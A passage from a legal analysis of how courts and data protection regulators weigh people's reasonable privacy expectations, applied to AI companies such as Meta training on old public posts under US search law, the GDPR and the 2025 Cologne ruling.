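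The premise that protection follows expectations is secure only if "expectations" means predictions. People keep their claims whatever they predict, as the resident of the burgled street does. A court that protected claims could therefore accept the rest of the argument without accepting its conclusion. It would then have to decide which claims deserve protection, and Gorsuch thinks judges should not do that.

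A survey can test whether expectations follow practice. Kugler and Strahilevitz distinguish two versions of this premise. In the fast version, people change their expectations within days or weeks of hearing about an important decision. In the slow version, expectations change over decades, as new rules affect how police behave and then appear in television dramas.

### What people expected before and after *Riley*

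Lawyers argued Riley's case near the end of the Court's term, when the date of a decision is easy to guess, so Kugler and Strahilevitz had an unusual opportunity to survey people just before and just after the ruling. The ruling was unanimous and surprising, and it made the front page of most of the largest newspapers, so it was as likely as any search decision to change public expectations.

A survey company recruited four separate samples of adult US citizens, matched to the census by age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant imagined someone arrested for cocaine possession or attempted murder, and considered eight physical searches and eight phone searches. The physical searches ranged from taking fingerprints to a body cavity search, and the phone searches from looking at recent calls to reading email.

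For each search, participants rated whether the arrested person would "reasonably expect" the police to do it, on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". They also said whether the Constitution lets police do it without a warrant. In the table, higher numbers mean more privacy.

| | 11–13 June 2014 | 1–2 July 2014 | May–June 2015 | July–August 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time from the ruling | Two weeks before | One week after | One year after | Two years after |
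| People surveyed | 700 | 751 | 1,399 | 1,294 |
| Expected privacy, phone searches (1 to 5) | 2.79 | 3.00 | 2.74 | 2.78 |
| Phone searches thought to need a warrant | 66% | 72% | 66% | 65% |
| Expected privacy, physical searches (1 to 5) | 2.31 | 2.41 | 2.34 | 2.40 |
| Physical searches thought to need a warrant | 48% | 50% | 47% | 48% |
| Had heard of the ruling | – | 40% | 21% | 22% |

The ruling raised expected privacy in phones by about a fifth of a point and changed beliefs about warrants by roughly half a search out of eight. Both changes were statistically significant, but differences between the four surveys accounted for less than half a per cent of the variation in answers. Both changes had disappeared a year later. Answers about physical searches, which the ruling did not affect, never changed significantly.

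The whole increase came from people who said they had heard of the ruling. One week after it, they scored 3.19 on expected privacy, against 2.88 for those who had not heard of it. A year later, people who said they remembered the ruling expected no more privacy than anyone else. Some of them were probably mistaken, since they did worse on quiz questions about the Court than the group surveyed a week after the ruling.

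At the end of the three later surveys, the researchers told everyone what the Court had decided and repeated the phone questions. Among people who had not known of the ruling, expected privacy rose from 2.83 to 3.67, four times the change that the actual news of the ruling had produced across the whole sample. Kugler and Strahilevitz distrust this result because people who have just read a fact in a survey tend to repeat it back. The same problem could affect surveys that explain AI training to people and then measure what they expect.

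Changing the crime changed people's answers about what police would do, but not their answers about warrants. Kugler and Strahilevitz suspect that some participants took "reasonably expect" to be about what police would bother to do. If so, those participants were predicting police behavior, even though the question included the word "reasonably."

The study is good evidence against the claim that court rulings quickly change people's expectations, but only for rulings that extend privacy. *Riley* gave people more protection, whereas the circularity objection is about losing it. Kugler and Strahilevitz acknowledge that people might respond differently to a loss, though they think this unlikely. Most Americans have also never been arrested, so participants were guessing about an experience they knew from television.

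The evidence on slow change is much weaker, and two years is a short time in which to look for it. Kugler and Strahilevitz cite a 1993 study by Christopher Slobogin and Joseph Schumacher, which found that people still regarded police use of informants and bank records as highly intrusive, although courts had approved both for years. Researchers can test for slow change by repeating the same questions for twenty years and comparing practices that spread with practices that did not, even if they cannot trace a change to one court decision. Kugler and Strahilevitz are therefore too quick to suggest that a theory whose effects appear only after a decade or two may be impossible to disprove.

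### Small intrusions

*Privacy Nicks* (Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan, 2024) argues that the law gradually wears privacy down, and that this can happen without any government announcement or anyone intending it. Courts and legislators look to social norms to decide what counts as a violation, and they ignore intrusions that seem too small to justify a case. People get used to these intrusions and may never hear of a ruling about them. When a slightly larger intrusion arrives, a judge compares it with the new normal and finds it minor too. The paper's examples include the cameras and sensors on doorbells, glasses and watches.

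Some of the side questions in the *Riley* surveys fit this account. Kugler and Strahilevitz also asked whether various kinds of police surveillance would violate people's reasonable expectations. The average answer fell from 4.03 in June 2014 to 3.75 in 2016 for secretly switching on a suspect's laptop camera, and from 2.67 to 2.47 for using facial recognition to look for known terrorists among fans entering the Super Bowl. The drop for the laptop camera was larger than the brief rise that *Riley* caused. Kugler and Strahilevitz correctly cite these falls to show that the ruling did not strengthen privacy expectations in general, but the falls are also consistent with people slowly getting used to cameras. They are far from proof of this, since answers about tracking cars by GPS stayed flat over the same two years and the study cannot identify what caused the falls.

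Donelson (2021), in *The Real Problem with Katz Circularity*, argues that the survey evidence does not address the main worry, that courts will treat improperly lowered expectations as a reason to refuse protection. This worry applies whether a court decision, a police habit or a popular gadget lowered them. He proposes dropping the subjective part of Harlan's test, so that nobody loses protection for being realistic. This would help the refugee in *Smith* but do less about doorbell cameras, because judges would still look at what society accepts, which can also change as people get used to the cameras.

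*Social Norms in Fourth Amendment Law* describes courts that decline to rule on a new kind of surveillance until norms about it are clear. This delay also influences the norms, because the surveillance continues and the courts give up their power to shape them. The paper also criticises courts that treat norms as permanently settled, which can preserve old prejudices about race, gender or class in the law.

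### Restoring an earlier balance

Courts could avoid circular reasoning by ignoring current expectations and comparing the present with a fixed point in the past. Orin Kerr, a law professor at Stanford, thinks judges have been doing this all along. His 2011 article *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* argues that when a new technology makes it much easier for police to gather evidence, courts tighten the rules until the government has roughly the power it had before, and that they loosen the rules when a technology makes it easier for criminals to escape. Since the 1920s, for example, police have been able to search a car without a warrant if they have good reason to think it contains contraband, because the driver could leave before a judge issued one.

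*Carpenter* fits the theory well. Police had always been able to follow a suspect, but the cost kept them from following everyone until phone records removed it. The Court restored an obstacle by requiring a warrant. Its reasoning did not depend on a survey of what people expect. The government also could not weaken the protection by publicising its surveillance, because the protection was based on how difficult surveillance used to be.

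The earlier balance is hard to describe. In *Chatrie*, the police obtained only two hours of a person's movements, and Gorsuch asked why that should be a search when an officer could have followed the same person for two hours without a warrant. He has a strong point if the balance is about how much police can learn about one suspect. Kagan instead described it in terms of what officers in an earlier age could not do, which was to go back in time and find out who had been near a building, and to do so for everybody at once. Both descriptions of the past are accurate, and they lead to opposite results. Kerr (2025) interprets both Harlan's test and the Court's separate property-based test as being about intrusion, which also gives less weight to what the public believes.

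### Applying the cases to AI companies

None of these decisions limits what Meta may do with its users' posts, because the Fourth Amendment restricts only the government. The reasons for restricting police do not apply directly to a company, which cannot arrest people and whose users can close their accounts. The usual remedy, keeping evidence out of a criminal trial, is also of little use against a company.

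The justices have shown little concern about what companies do with data. In *Chatrie*, Kagan mentioned without objection that Google uses location records to improve its apps. Gorsuch treated the records as the user's property but accepted that Google could use them for certain purposes. Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented, thought the user lost his protection against the police precisely because he let Google use the records. A platform that trains AI on its own users' posts is much more like Google improving its apps than a detective with a warrant, so *Chatrie* would offer little support to a user who relied on it against Meta.

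Some of the reasoning is still useful. Gorsuch compared Google to a valet, who may park a diner's car but does not own it. A person who accepts this can also say that giving Facebook a photo to display did not allow it to use the photo for everything. Kagan observed that Google's prompts did not tell users how often or how precisely the service would record their location, and she would not infer from a tap on a screen that they had knowingly shared all their movements. This is a good reason to ask what a notice about AI training told people before inferring anything from their failure to object.

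*Carpenter* may also help people who object to scraping. The Court held that a complete record of someone's journeys is different from a single journey, which anyone on the street can see. Similarly, fifteen years of public comments scraped and collected under one name reveal far more than one comment does. The comparison fits companies that build profiles of people, or face databases like Clearview AI's, better than it fits training, which is not meant to produce a file on anyone.

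The circularity objection is more serious for AI training than for police searches. Kugler and Strahilevitz worry little about slow change, mainly because most people never see a search and so cannot get used to one. But chatbots appear inside apps that people open every day. Users cannot watch the training, but they see its product and read news stories about it, and both make it easier to claim that everyone knows what happens to posts. Companies also don't need a court's approval before a practice spreads, and many companies can establish a norm together without planning to. If judges applied a condition like the one in *Kyllo* to AI, old posts would lose protection as more people used chatbots.

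Judges could restore an earlier balance by asking what others were able to do with a public post in 2011, which did not include using it to help build an AI system that writes. In search cases, American courts have a reason to maintain the old balance, because the Fourth Amendment is meant to limit the government's power over people. No comparable principle establishes that the balance between internet users and technology companies in 2011 was fair, so a company could argue that it was never worth preserving.

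## What data protection regulators ask about expectations

American search law does not restrict Meta, but data protection law in the EU does. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, a company needs a legal ground for everything it does with personal data. Consent and legitimate interest are two of these grounds, and the law does not rank them. A judge applying Harlan's test considers expectations at the start. Under the GDPR they come up near the end, as one factor among several, so whether people expected a use does not settle whether it is lawful.

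### The three steps

A company that relies on legitimate interest has to work through three steps before it starts and record its reasoning. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) explained how regulators should check those steps for AI models in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the Irish regulator had requested.

1. **Interest.** The company names what it wants to achieve. The aim must be lawful, precise, and real rather than speculative.
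2. **Necessity.** Using the data must serve that aim, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve it just as well.
3. **Balancing.** The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest.

Meta can easily show a legitimate interest, since the EDPB lists a chatbot that assists users among the aims that may qualify. Necessity is harder to establish, because regulators are supposed to pay particular attention to the amount of personal data used. One could argue that a company with billions of recent posts does not need those from 2011. The company would answer that models improve with more data and that older posts contain things newer ones lack. Only the company can test whether the older posts improve its models, so a regulator has to demand the results or rely on the company's claims.

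In the balancing test, the company considers how the use would affect people and whether they could reasonably expect it. The effect depends on the kind of data, how the company handles it and the possible consequences. If people's interests outweigh the company's, it can add safeguards and repeat the test, but safeguards that the law already requires don't count. The EDPB suggests leaving a reasonable time between collecting the data and training on it, so that people can act, and offering an unconditional opt-out. The right to object in Article 21 of the GDPR is narrower than this opt-out, because people must give reasons that relate to their own situation and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds.

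Safeguards can compensate for a use of data that people did not expect. Meta's longer notice period and simpler objection form in 2025 did not make AI training more foreseeable to someone posting in 2011, but they could still count in its favour. A court in Cologne weighed both when it let the training go ahead.

### The criteria in Opinion 28/2024

The EDPB gives expectations a key role in the balance, partly because people find it hard to picture everything a company might do with an AI model. Regulators should consider:

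- whether the data was publicly available, and whether the person made it public
- what relationship the person has with the company, if any
- the nature of the service and the context in which the company collected the data
- the website the data came from and the privacy settings it offers
- what else the model might be good for
- whether people know that their data is online at all

The table applies most of these to the 2011 holiday photo, first for Meta and then for an outside company that copies the photo from Facebook.

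| | Meta trains on the photo | Another company scrapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Public availability | The account holder made it public | The account holder made it public |
| Relationship | A user since 2010, whom Meta can message | None |
| Source and settings | Meta's own site, where the user could have chosen a smaller audience | A site whose terms forbid scraping without Meta's permission |
| Other uses of the model | Partly visible in apps the user opens | Often impossible for the user to find out |
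| Knowing the photo is online | The account holder knows, but the friend on the quay may not | The account holder knows, but the friend on the quay may not |

Meta does better than the scraper on three rows. The friend, who published nothing, has the strongest case against both.

The EDPB's list does not include the age of the photo. A regulator could consider it as part of the context of collection, and Recital 47 of the GDPR refers to what people can expect at the time their data is collected. But the EDPB quotes that phrase without applying it to data from before generative AI.

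Under regulators' guidance, people are less likely to have expected a use of their data if the company did not inform them of it, but giving them all the information the law requires does not show that they expected it. A passage about AI training in a privacy policy does not necessarily make the training expected either. This rule is sound because, if a notice were enough, a company could create any expectation it wanted by writing it down, and the circularity objection would apply in full.

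The EDPB supports its caution with a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice in a dispute between Meta and the German competition authority. The Court accepted that improving a product could be a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could outweigh the interests of Facebook's users, given the scale of the processing, its effect on them and the fact that they could not reasonably expect it. The judgment helps the person in Germany less than its wording suggests, because the case was largely about data Meta had gathered from people's activity outside Facebook, and tracking someone across other websites is more intrusive than reusing a caption they published.

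### The draft guidelines on scraping

The Irish regulator's request covered both a platform's own data and data from elsewhere. The EDPB has since written separately about scraping in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, which it adopted on 7 July 2026. The public consultation closed on 30 October. The draft applies to private companies that scrape the web themselves, pay someone else to do so or reuse a scraped dataset. It does not apply to Meta's training on Facebook posts, for which the 2024 opinion is still the main guide.

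The EDPB notes that scrapers will rarely be able to rely on consent. It also says that posting something on a public page does not amount to consenting to scraping, and neither does the absence of a robots.txt file. A site's operator uses this text file to tell automated visitors which pages to leave alone, but scrapers can ignore it.

In its passage on expectations, the EDPB gives them an important role in the balancing test and repeats that a notice alone is not sufficient. It then observes that, after the developments of recent years, people may be aware that third parties can collect and reuse what they publish, but that nobody can assume people always expect this, for every purpose, company and type of data. It lists much the same factors as the opinion, but adds a website's restrictions on scraping and the person's characteristics, such as whether they are a child or a public figure.

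People who make something public are generally more likely to expect others to process it. This is a reasonable prediction, but it is much weaker evidence of what others are entitled to do. The EDPB therefore treats public availability as evidence that does not settle the question by itself.

Two of the EDPB's examples show how much users' reasonable expectations depend on the website. In Example 4, someone uploads their data to a content-sharing platform that is open to all, does not prohibit scraping and tells its users that scraping may happen. The EDPB concludes that they can reasonably expect third parties to scrape the data for AI development. In Example 5, users cannot reasonably expect this, because the platform blocks scrapers with robots.txt and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out automated programs) and states that its users' data may not be used for AI.

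Users do the same thing on both platforms, but the operators have decided and announced different policies. Few users ever look at a robots.txt file, and the EDPB allows for this by giving weight to restrictions that people are aware of. The outcome in Example 5 depends mostly on the express statement. A platform may also block scrapers for reasons that have little to do with its users, such as wanting to train on the posts itself or sell access to them. The person in Germany can use Facebook's ban as a good argument against an outside scraper, but not against Meta.

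A missing robots.txt restriction is especially weak evidence of expectations about old posts. A forum operator who left a site open to crawlers in 2011 usually wanted it to appear in search results. The operator could have blocked every crawler, but could not have refused AI companies while admitting search engines. OpenAI did not announce GPTBot, the crawler that site owners can block by name, until August 2023. Leaving the site open therefore doesn't show what the operator, let alone the users, would have thought of AI training.

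### Old posts in the draft

The EDPB describes what people may know now, but does not explain how that applies to something they posted when they could not have known it. Suppose that in 2026 a company scrapes two comments the same person wrote on the same page, one about rail fares from January 2023 and another from 2011. If present awareness counts, the company's case is the same for both. If awareness at the time of writing counts, its case is much weaker for the older one. Both readings fit the draft, and a company will naturally prefer the first.

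The EDPB's Example 7 describes a developer who would generally pass the balancing test, and it does not mention the age of the data. The developer uses only freely accessible material that people have manifestly made public, and leaves out works whose owners have objected to text and data mining. It also limits memorisation, helps people exercise their rights and publishes its sources. A developer could meet all these conditions and still include posts from 2011.

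The age of posts does matter elsewhere in the draft. The EDPB points out that people rarely delete what they publish online, so a scraper may collect many years of it, and that collecting more increases the interference with privacy. Its list of possible safeguards includes limits based on time periods. A company could use these to exclude everything from before, say, November 2022, but the EDPB does not recommend a particular date or connect the limits to expectations.

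The age of data most clearly affects the rules on notice, where it favours the company. A company that obtains personal data from someone other than the person concerned must normally inform that person. Article 14 of the GDPR makes an exception where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and the number of people, the age of the data and the company's safeguards all count towards the exception.

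Example 2 applies the exception to a developer who collects a very large amount of data from social media pages and discussion forums, going back twenty years. The EDPB accepts that informing each person who wrote the posts would take disproportionate effort, as the data contains no direct identifiers and the developer has no link with them. The developer only has to publish a notice on its website and take measures such as leaving out pages where people are directly identifiable. In Example 3, a developer collects two years of discussion from a closed group of 5,000 people, with their full names and email addresses, and has to inform each of them.

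The people who posted twenty years ago are the least likely to have expected AI training, and they may hear nothing about it. A developer cannot write to a forum user known only by a nickname from 2006, and identifying these people in order to warn them would be worse for their privacy. A notice on the website of a company they have never heard of will reach almost none of them.

The exception covers only the duty to inform, so the developer in Example 2 still has to pass the balancing test. The lack of notice should count against the developer in that test, because the EDPB wrote in its 2024 opinion that not informing people can contribute to their not expecting the use. A developer who relies on the age of the data to avoid sending notices should therefore need stronger safeguards. The draft guidelines do not make this connection, but the final version could do so in a sentence.

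The limits of Example 2 also help the person in Germany. Earlier in the draft, the EDPB counts pictures, along with names and contact details, as data that directly identifies people. A developer who followed the example closely would leave out the photo of two faces on the quay but could keep an unsigned forum comment from the same summer.

### Clearview AI

Regulators had already dealt with the use of old photos in a new technology when they investigated the face-search company Clearview AI. Clearview argued that the pictures it had copied were publicly available. In February 2021, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial regulators rejected this defence and found that the company needed consent. The Italian, Greek and French regulators each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024.

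France's regulator, the CNIL, relied on expectations when it rejected legitimate interest as a legal ground for Clearview's use of people's photos. It reasoned that people whose photos are on websites and social networks do not reasonably expect a company to feed them into a facial recognition system that police forces can use. The CNIL fined Clearview in October 2022, almost three years after newspapers had exposed the company, but made no exception for photos posted after that. In effect, it treated a reasonable expectation as a claim about what others are allowed to do, so it did not need to ask when people had posted their photos.

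Regulators would find it harder to reach the same result for AI training. Clearview existed to identify individuals, using biometric data that the GDPR specially protects, and its customers could act against the people it found. Using the holiday photo to train a chatbot has no such direct consequence for the person in it. But Clearview could delete a face from its database, whereas the EDPB accepts that companies cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model.

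### Australia and Brazil

Two regulators outside Europe have given more weight to when old posts were written. One is the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which published guidance on training generative AI in October 2024. Under Australian privacy law, an organisation usually needs consent to use personal information for a new purpose, unless that purpose is related to the original one and the person would reasonably expect it. The regulator warned that organisations will often find it difficult to show that people expected AI training, especially if they provided the information before the technology was known.

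Expectations carry more weight in the Australian test than in the European one. In Australia, an organisation that cannot show a reasonable expectation normally has to ask for consent. In the EU, the overall balance of interests can still favour it. However, the Australian document is guidance on how the regulator interprets the law, and it did not order Meta to do anything.

On 2 July 2024 Brazil's data protection regulator, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop training AI on its Brazilian users' personal data, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day it failed to comply. Brazil's data protection law allows companies to rely on legitimate interest, provided they respect people's legitimate expectations. The ANPD reasoned that people use Meta's platforms to keep in touch with friends, their community and companies they like, and would not necessarily expect Meta to train AI on everything they shared,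 including posts from many years earlier, when such systems did not exist. The ANPD was also concerned about children's data, unclear information and obstacles to objecting.

The ANPD lifted the ban on 30 August, after Meta agreed to a plan that gave users clearer notice and an easier way to object. Better notice in 2024 cannot change what someone expected when they posted in 2011, so if the age of the posts had been decisive, the plan would have had to exclude the old ones. The ANPD treated the missing expectation much as the EDPB does, as a problem that a company can fix with safeguards.

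### A special clause for AI

In November 2025 the European Commission tried to settle part of the matter by proposing the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It included a new Article 88c of the GDPR, which would let companies rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, where appropriate, unless the interests of the people concerned outweighed theirs. Companies would have to be more transparent and give everyone an unconditional right to object. In an accompanying explanatory passage, the Commission asked companies to consider people's reasonable expectations "based on their relationship with the controller", meaning the company in charge of the data. The passage did not mention when people had posted the data.

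The EU's national governments, which negotiate in the Council, explicitly opposed the article in a draft dated 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In the next draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, they deleted the article and added a weaker passage to the introductory recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding. Under that passage, AI development "may be regarded as carried out for a legitimate interest", subject to the usual balancing.

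Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, complained that both halves of the Commission's bargain had gone, the clearer legal ground for AI developers and the unconditional right to object for users. That left the ordinary balancing test, with Opinion 28/2024 as the working framework, and he criticised that opinion for leaving so much to regulators' discretion. His think tank, the International Center for Law & Economics, had supported the article. He conceded that a determined regulator could work around either version.

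The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the governments had agreed on a negotiating position, which brings back the deleted clause as Article 88bis. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that the new article would expressly allow companies to process personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. The balancing test would remain. The governments thus restored the part of the bargain that favoured developers, but people would have only the ordinary right to object under Article 21, with its conditions.

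In September Max Schrems, the founder of the privacy group noyb, warned in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that everything people have ever entered into digital systems "becomes fair game for AI corporations to use". After the vote, noyb's *AI* (2026) called the new article "digital expropriation". The group argues that the law would automatically assume that AI companies have an overriding interest, even in chats and posts from decades ago.

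The last part of noyb's criticism goes too far. Legitimate interest under Article 6 includes the balancing test, so a company would still have to show that people's interests do not outweigh its own. Meta has also already been training on posts from its early years under the present law, so the clause would not newly open old posts to AI companies. But noyb is right that the references to existing rights add no new protection. It also has reason to worry about the balancing test, because a judge could take a special clause for AI as a sign that lawmakers want AI companies to win close cases.

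Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although noyb counts Germany among the supporters of the AI clause. Both accounts can be right, since Germany's reported objections were about other matters, such as trade secrets and cookie rules. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Negotiations with the Council and the Commission will follow and could remove the clause.

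Another article in the Council's text, the proposed Article 25a, could matter more for old posts. As Cornelißen describes it, data stripped of names and other direct identifiers would not count as personal data for a third party that cannot work out whose data it is. The GDPR would then not apply to a developer who bought old posts in that form, and nobody would have to consider what their writers expected. That condition may be hard to meet, because a post's exact wording can identify its author.

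## Which moment counts: posting, notice or use

Where the GDPR does apply, a judge who weighs people's expectations has to choose the date on which to assess them. The person in Germany published the ferry photo in 2011, Meta emailed its users in April 2025, and the training began that May. The person could reasonably expect different things on each date.

### Three rules for a fifteen-year archive

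A judge could assess expectations at the time of posting, so that AI training counts as expected only if a reasonable person could have foreseen it that day. Under a notice rule, the judge would ask what the person could expect once the company had told them of the new use, and would apply that expectation to every older post they left public afterward. Under a use rule, the judge would ask what people in general could expect on the day of training, whether or not anyone had told them.

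The person's account holds fifteen years of public posts. Under the posting rule, training on any post made before AI training became foreseeable permanently counts as unexpected. Under the notice rule, training on the whole archive becomes expected at once, provided the notice reached the person. That rule does not cover a user who died in 2019 and whose profile is still public, or the friend on the quay, whom nobody notified. The use rule also covers the whole archive, and it does not require the company to contact anyone.

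Developers keep training new models, so the use rule can give different answers for the same photo depending on when a company trains on it. A company that trained on the 2011 photo in 2020 did something hardly any Facebook user could have foreseen. A company that does the same in 2026 can point to years of news coverage, much of it about companies that trained earlier. The first companies to ignore people's expectations would make it easier for later ones to meet the standard. This is the circularity objection, with companies in place of the police.

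The posting rule avoids this, because nobody can change what people knew in 2011. It needs refining for cases where someone shared a photo with friends in 2011 and made it public in 2024. The sensible date is then 2024, because the person didn't offer the photo to strangers until that year.

### Recital 47 and the scraper

The GDPR mentions reasonable expectations in Recital 47, not in Article 6, which sets out legitimate interest. The recital calls for a careful assessment of whether someone can reasonably expect the processing "at the time and in the context of the collection" of the data. Facebook collected the ferry photo when the person uploaded it, so for Meta this wording amounts to the posting rule.

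Under the recital's next sentence, people's interests may prevail if a company processes their data in circumstances where they "do not reasonably expect further processing". The sentence doesn't specify when to judge those expectations. It is more natural to judge them at collection and to read this sentence as describing what may follow if people did not reasonably expect the processing then. A company can argue that the relevant circumstances are those of the training itself, in 2025, after weeks of emails and news stories, but that reading would make the phrase about the time of collection redundant.

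The clause produces an odd result for scrapers. If a company copies the ferry photo from the open web in 2026, it collects the photo that year, so on a literal reading the expectations of 2026 count. Meta, which hosted the photo and can message the person, would have to satisfy the expectations of 2011, while the scraper would only have to satisfy those of 2026. A scraper that copied the photo in 2012 and kept the file would also be worse off than one that copied it in 2026.

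The words "in the context" help a little, because the person has no relationship with the scraper and Facebook's terms forbid scraping. A better solution is to use the date the person gave up the data, whoever collects it afterwards. Publishing the photo was the last decision the person made about who could see it. They take no part in the scraping and don't know it is happening, so it makes little sense to ask what they expected at that moment. This reading stretches the ordinary meaning of "collection", and the EDPB has not adopted it in its guidance.

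### What the Cologne court decided

The Higher Regional Court in Cologne, Germany, had to choose which date counts in a case about Meta's AI training (15 UKl 2/25). In May 2025 Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer organisation for North Rhine-Westphalia, asked the court for an urgent order against the training. It challenged only the use of public content from Facebook and Instagram, not the use of people's conversations with Meta's chatbot. The court held a hearing on 22 May and refused the order the next day.

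In urgent proceedings, German judges make a summary review, without the full evidence of a trial. Meta only had to show that its facts were more likely true than not.

The judges accepted that building a chatbot adapted to regional habits was a legitimate aim. The consumer organisation had suggested less intrusive methods, such as training on anonymised or synthetic data, or only on people's conversations with the chatbot, but the judges found none of these reliable enough. According to the law firm BDK Advokati's summary, *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, they accepted Meta's argument that these methods would produce an inferior product.

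In the balancing test, they gave most weight to the consequences for people and to whether people had to anticipate such a use when Meta collected their data. They cited the sentence of Recital 47 that specifies no time, but applied the time of collection. In effect, they adopted the posting rule without discussing the alternatives.

They reasoned that further exposure would not usually cause new social or professional harm, because the posts were already public and could be found through a search engine. They took seriously the risk that the model would memorise and reproduce personal data, and accepted that Meta could delete such data from a trained model only to a limited extent. Meta assured them that it would leave the data out of future training, so that its traces would fade.

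Meta also removed names, phone numbers, card numbers and similar identifiers from the training data. But heise online's *Cologne ruling* points out that the company did not conceal faces in photos. Removing those identifiers would do little to protect the two people on the quay.

### The date of 26 June 2024

The judges found that people had to expect training only on data they posted from 26 June 2024 onward. Meta had announced on 10 June that it would start training on that date. It postponed the plan beforehand, but the judges thought its basic intention was clear by 26 June.

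Meta had submitted press releases from large AI companies to show that scraping for AI was common practice. The court held that an industry's habits, which may themselves be abusive, do not shape people's legitimate expectations. On this point the court applied a normative standard, so companies cannot lower people's protection by making a practice common.

The judges' other reasons concerned what people could have predicted. They wrote that for a long time, large parts of the public had not known the term "artificial intelligence" or that developers need large amounts of data to train it. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people who put data on the open web might have had to expect scraping for AI, but the judges left this point open because Meta had not pursued it. They saw good reasons not to extend that expectation to accounts on social networks, which often offer some protection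 against scraping, as Facebook's terms do.

If that aside is right, people could foresee scraping by a stranger about nineteen months before they could foresee training by the platform they used. This is plausible as a forecast, but it would be perverse to give the stranger more freedom because of it, and doing so would repeat the odd result of Recital 47.

Facebook's users could expect it to use their posts for general product improvements, but the judges held that AI training went far beyond this. They noted that Hamburg's data protection commissioner had distinguished at the hearing between AI that merely improves an existing service and a stand-alone model that anyone can use. Using the ferry caption to improve Facebook's own translation button would fall in the first category. Llama falls in the second, because other companies can download it and build their own products on it.

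Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025) reports the commissioner's view that people could not foresee AI training on "historical" data. He also argued at the hearing that Meta had stored this data only so that people could communicate on the platform. This argument does not depend on how much people had heard about AI, so it would apply equally well to a post from last week.

### Why Meta could still use the older posts

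The court's date of 26 June 2024 did not exclude any older posts from the training. For posts from that date onwards, the judges considered the expectation sufficient. They recognised that Meta's aims were mainly commercial, but held that people's interests did not outweigh them. Older posts needed a stronger justification, for which the judges relied on the opt-out and the importance of Meta's interest.

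Users could make their posts private or object, and the judges found that the objection form was easy to use and that about six weeks was enough time. They also found Meta's emails clear, since Meta stated in them that the material included everything a user had shared publicly since opening the account. They admitted that the choice involved technical questions about AI that an average user could hardly assess, but thought that anyone in doubt could object.

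The judges then gave Meta's interest very great weight. They cited the recitals of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, where lawmakers stated their aim of making the EU a leader in secure, trustworthy and ethical AI. They wrote that a ban would have struck at the core of Meta's interest, because Meta needed large amounts of data, and very probably this data in particular, to adapt the model to the region.

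This is the weakest step in the judgment. The judges noted earlier that the AI Act leaves the GDPR in place. If it does, a general aim in the Act's recitals is weak support for giving less protection under the GDPR. An aim of leading in *trustworthy* AI could also count in favour of the people whose data a company uses.

The friend on the quay could only ask the account holder to act, and no objection was possible for accounts belonging to schools, clubs and businesses. The judges acknowledged all this but held that Meta's interest still prevailed, because its safeguards made the intrusion fairly small and any particular person was unlikely to suffer a concrete disadvantage.

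The court therefore used the posting rule to decide what people could expect and something close to the notice rule to decide what Meta could do. If an account holder could not have expected their old posts to be used for training, Meta only had to offer them a way to opt out. The lack of expectation made no practical difference for the friend.

### Sorting the three posts

The Hamburg commissioner agreed with the judges in principle but would have set the date later, at 27 May 2025, the day training began. He confirmed that his view covered pictures as well as text. The table applies his date, the court's, and the release of ChatGPT to the three example posts. The last column gives the share of the fifteen-year archive whose use in training would count as expected under each date, assuming the person posted at a steady rate until training began.

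| Training counts as expected from | Holiday photo, 2011 | Comment on rail fares, January 2023 | Post, August 2024 | Share of the archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT (a possibility the court raised only for scraping) | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | About 17% |
| 26 June 2024, the court's date | No | No | Yes | About 6% |
| 27 May 2025, the commissioner's date | No | No | No | None |

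The holiday photo falls outside on every date. All three posts would become expected under the notice rule once the person had received the April 2025 emails, and under the use rule by the start of training at the latest.

The court and the commissioner disagree only about the post from August 2024, when Meta had put its plan on hold and promised users more information before going ahead. A careful reader could conclude that Meta still wanted to train on public posts, but also that the regulators might never allow it. The court resolved this doubt in Meta's favour, although Meta had the burden of proof.

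The commissioner's date is too late, because users who received an email in April could hardly be surprised when Meta trained on something they posted in May. A date in mid-April 2025 would match what Meta had told people better than either of the other dates.

### Criticism

On the day of the Cologne hearing, the Norwegian Consumer Council (2025) wrote to Meta that people who had shared their data earlier could not reasonably have expected AI training. It relied on the Court of Justice's 2023 judgment in *Bundeskartellamt*, Meta's dispute with the German competition authority. The Court had rejected legitimate interest as a ground for Meta's personalised advertising, partly because users could not reasonably expect Meta to use their data for this without their consent.

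That ruling is hard to explain if reasonable expectations are predictions. By 2023 Facebook had been showing personalised advertisements for well over a decade, and anyone who used it could predict more of them. The Court must therefore have meant what users were entitled to expect. The Cologne judges cited the same case when they refused to let industry habits count. But if years of visible advertising did not make advertising reasonably expected, it is hard to see how a single announcement, soon postponed, could make AI training so. If the standard is consistently what users are entitled to expect, training on even the post from August 2024 should count as unexpected.

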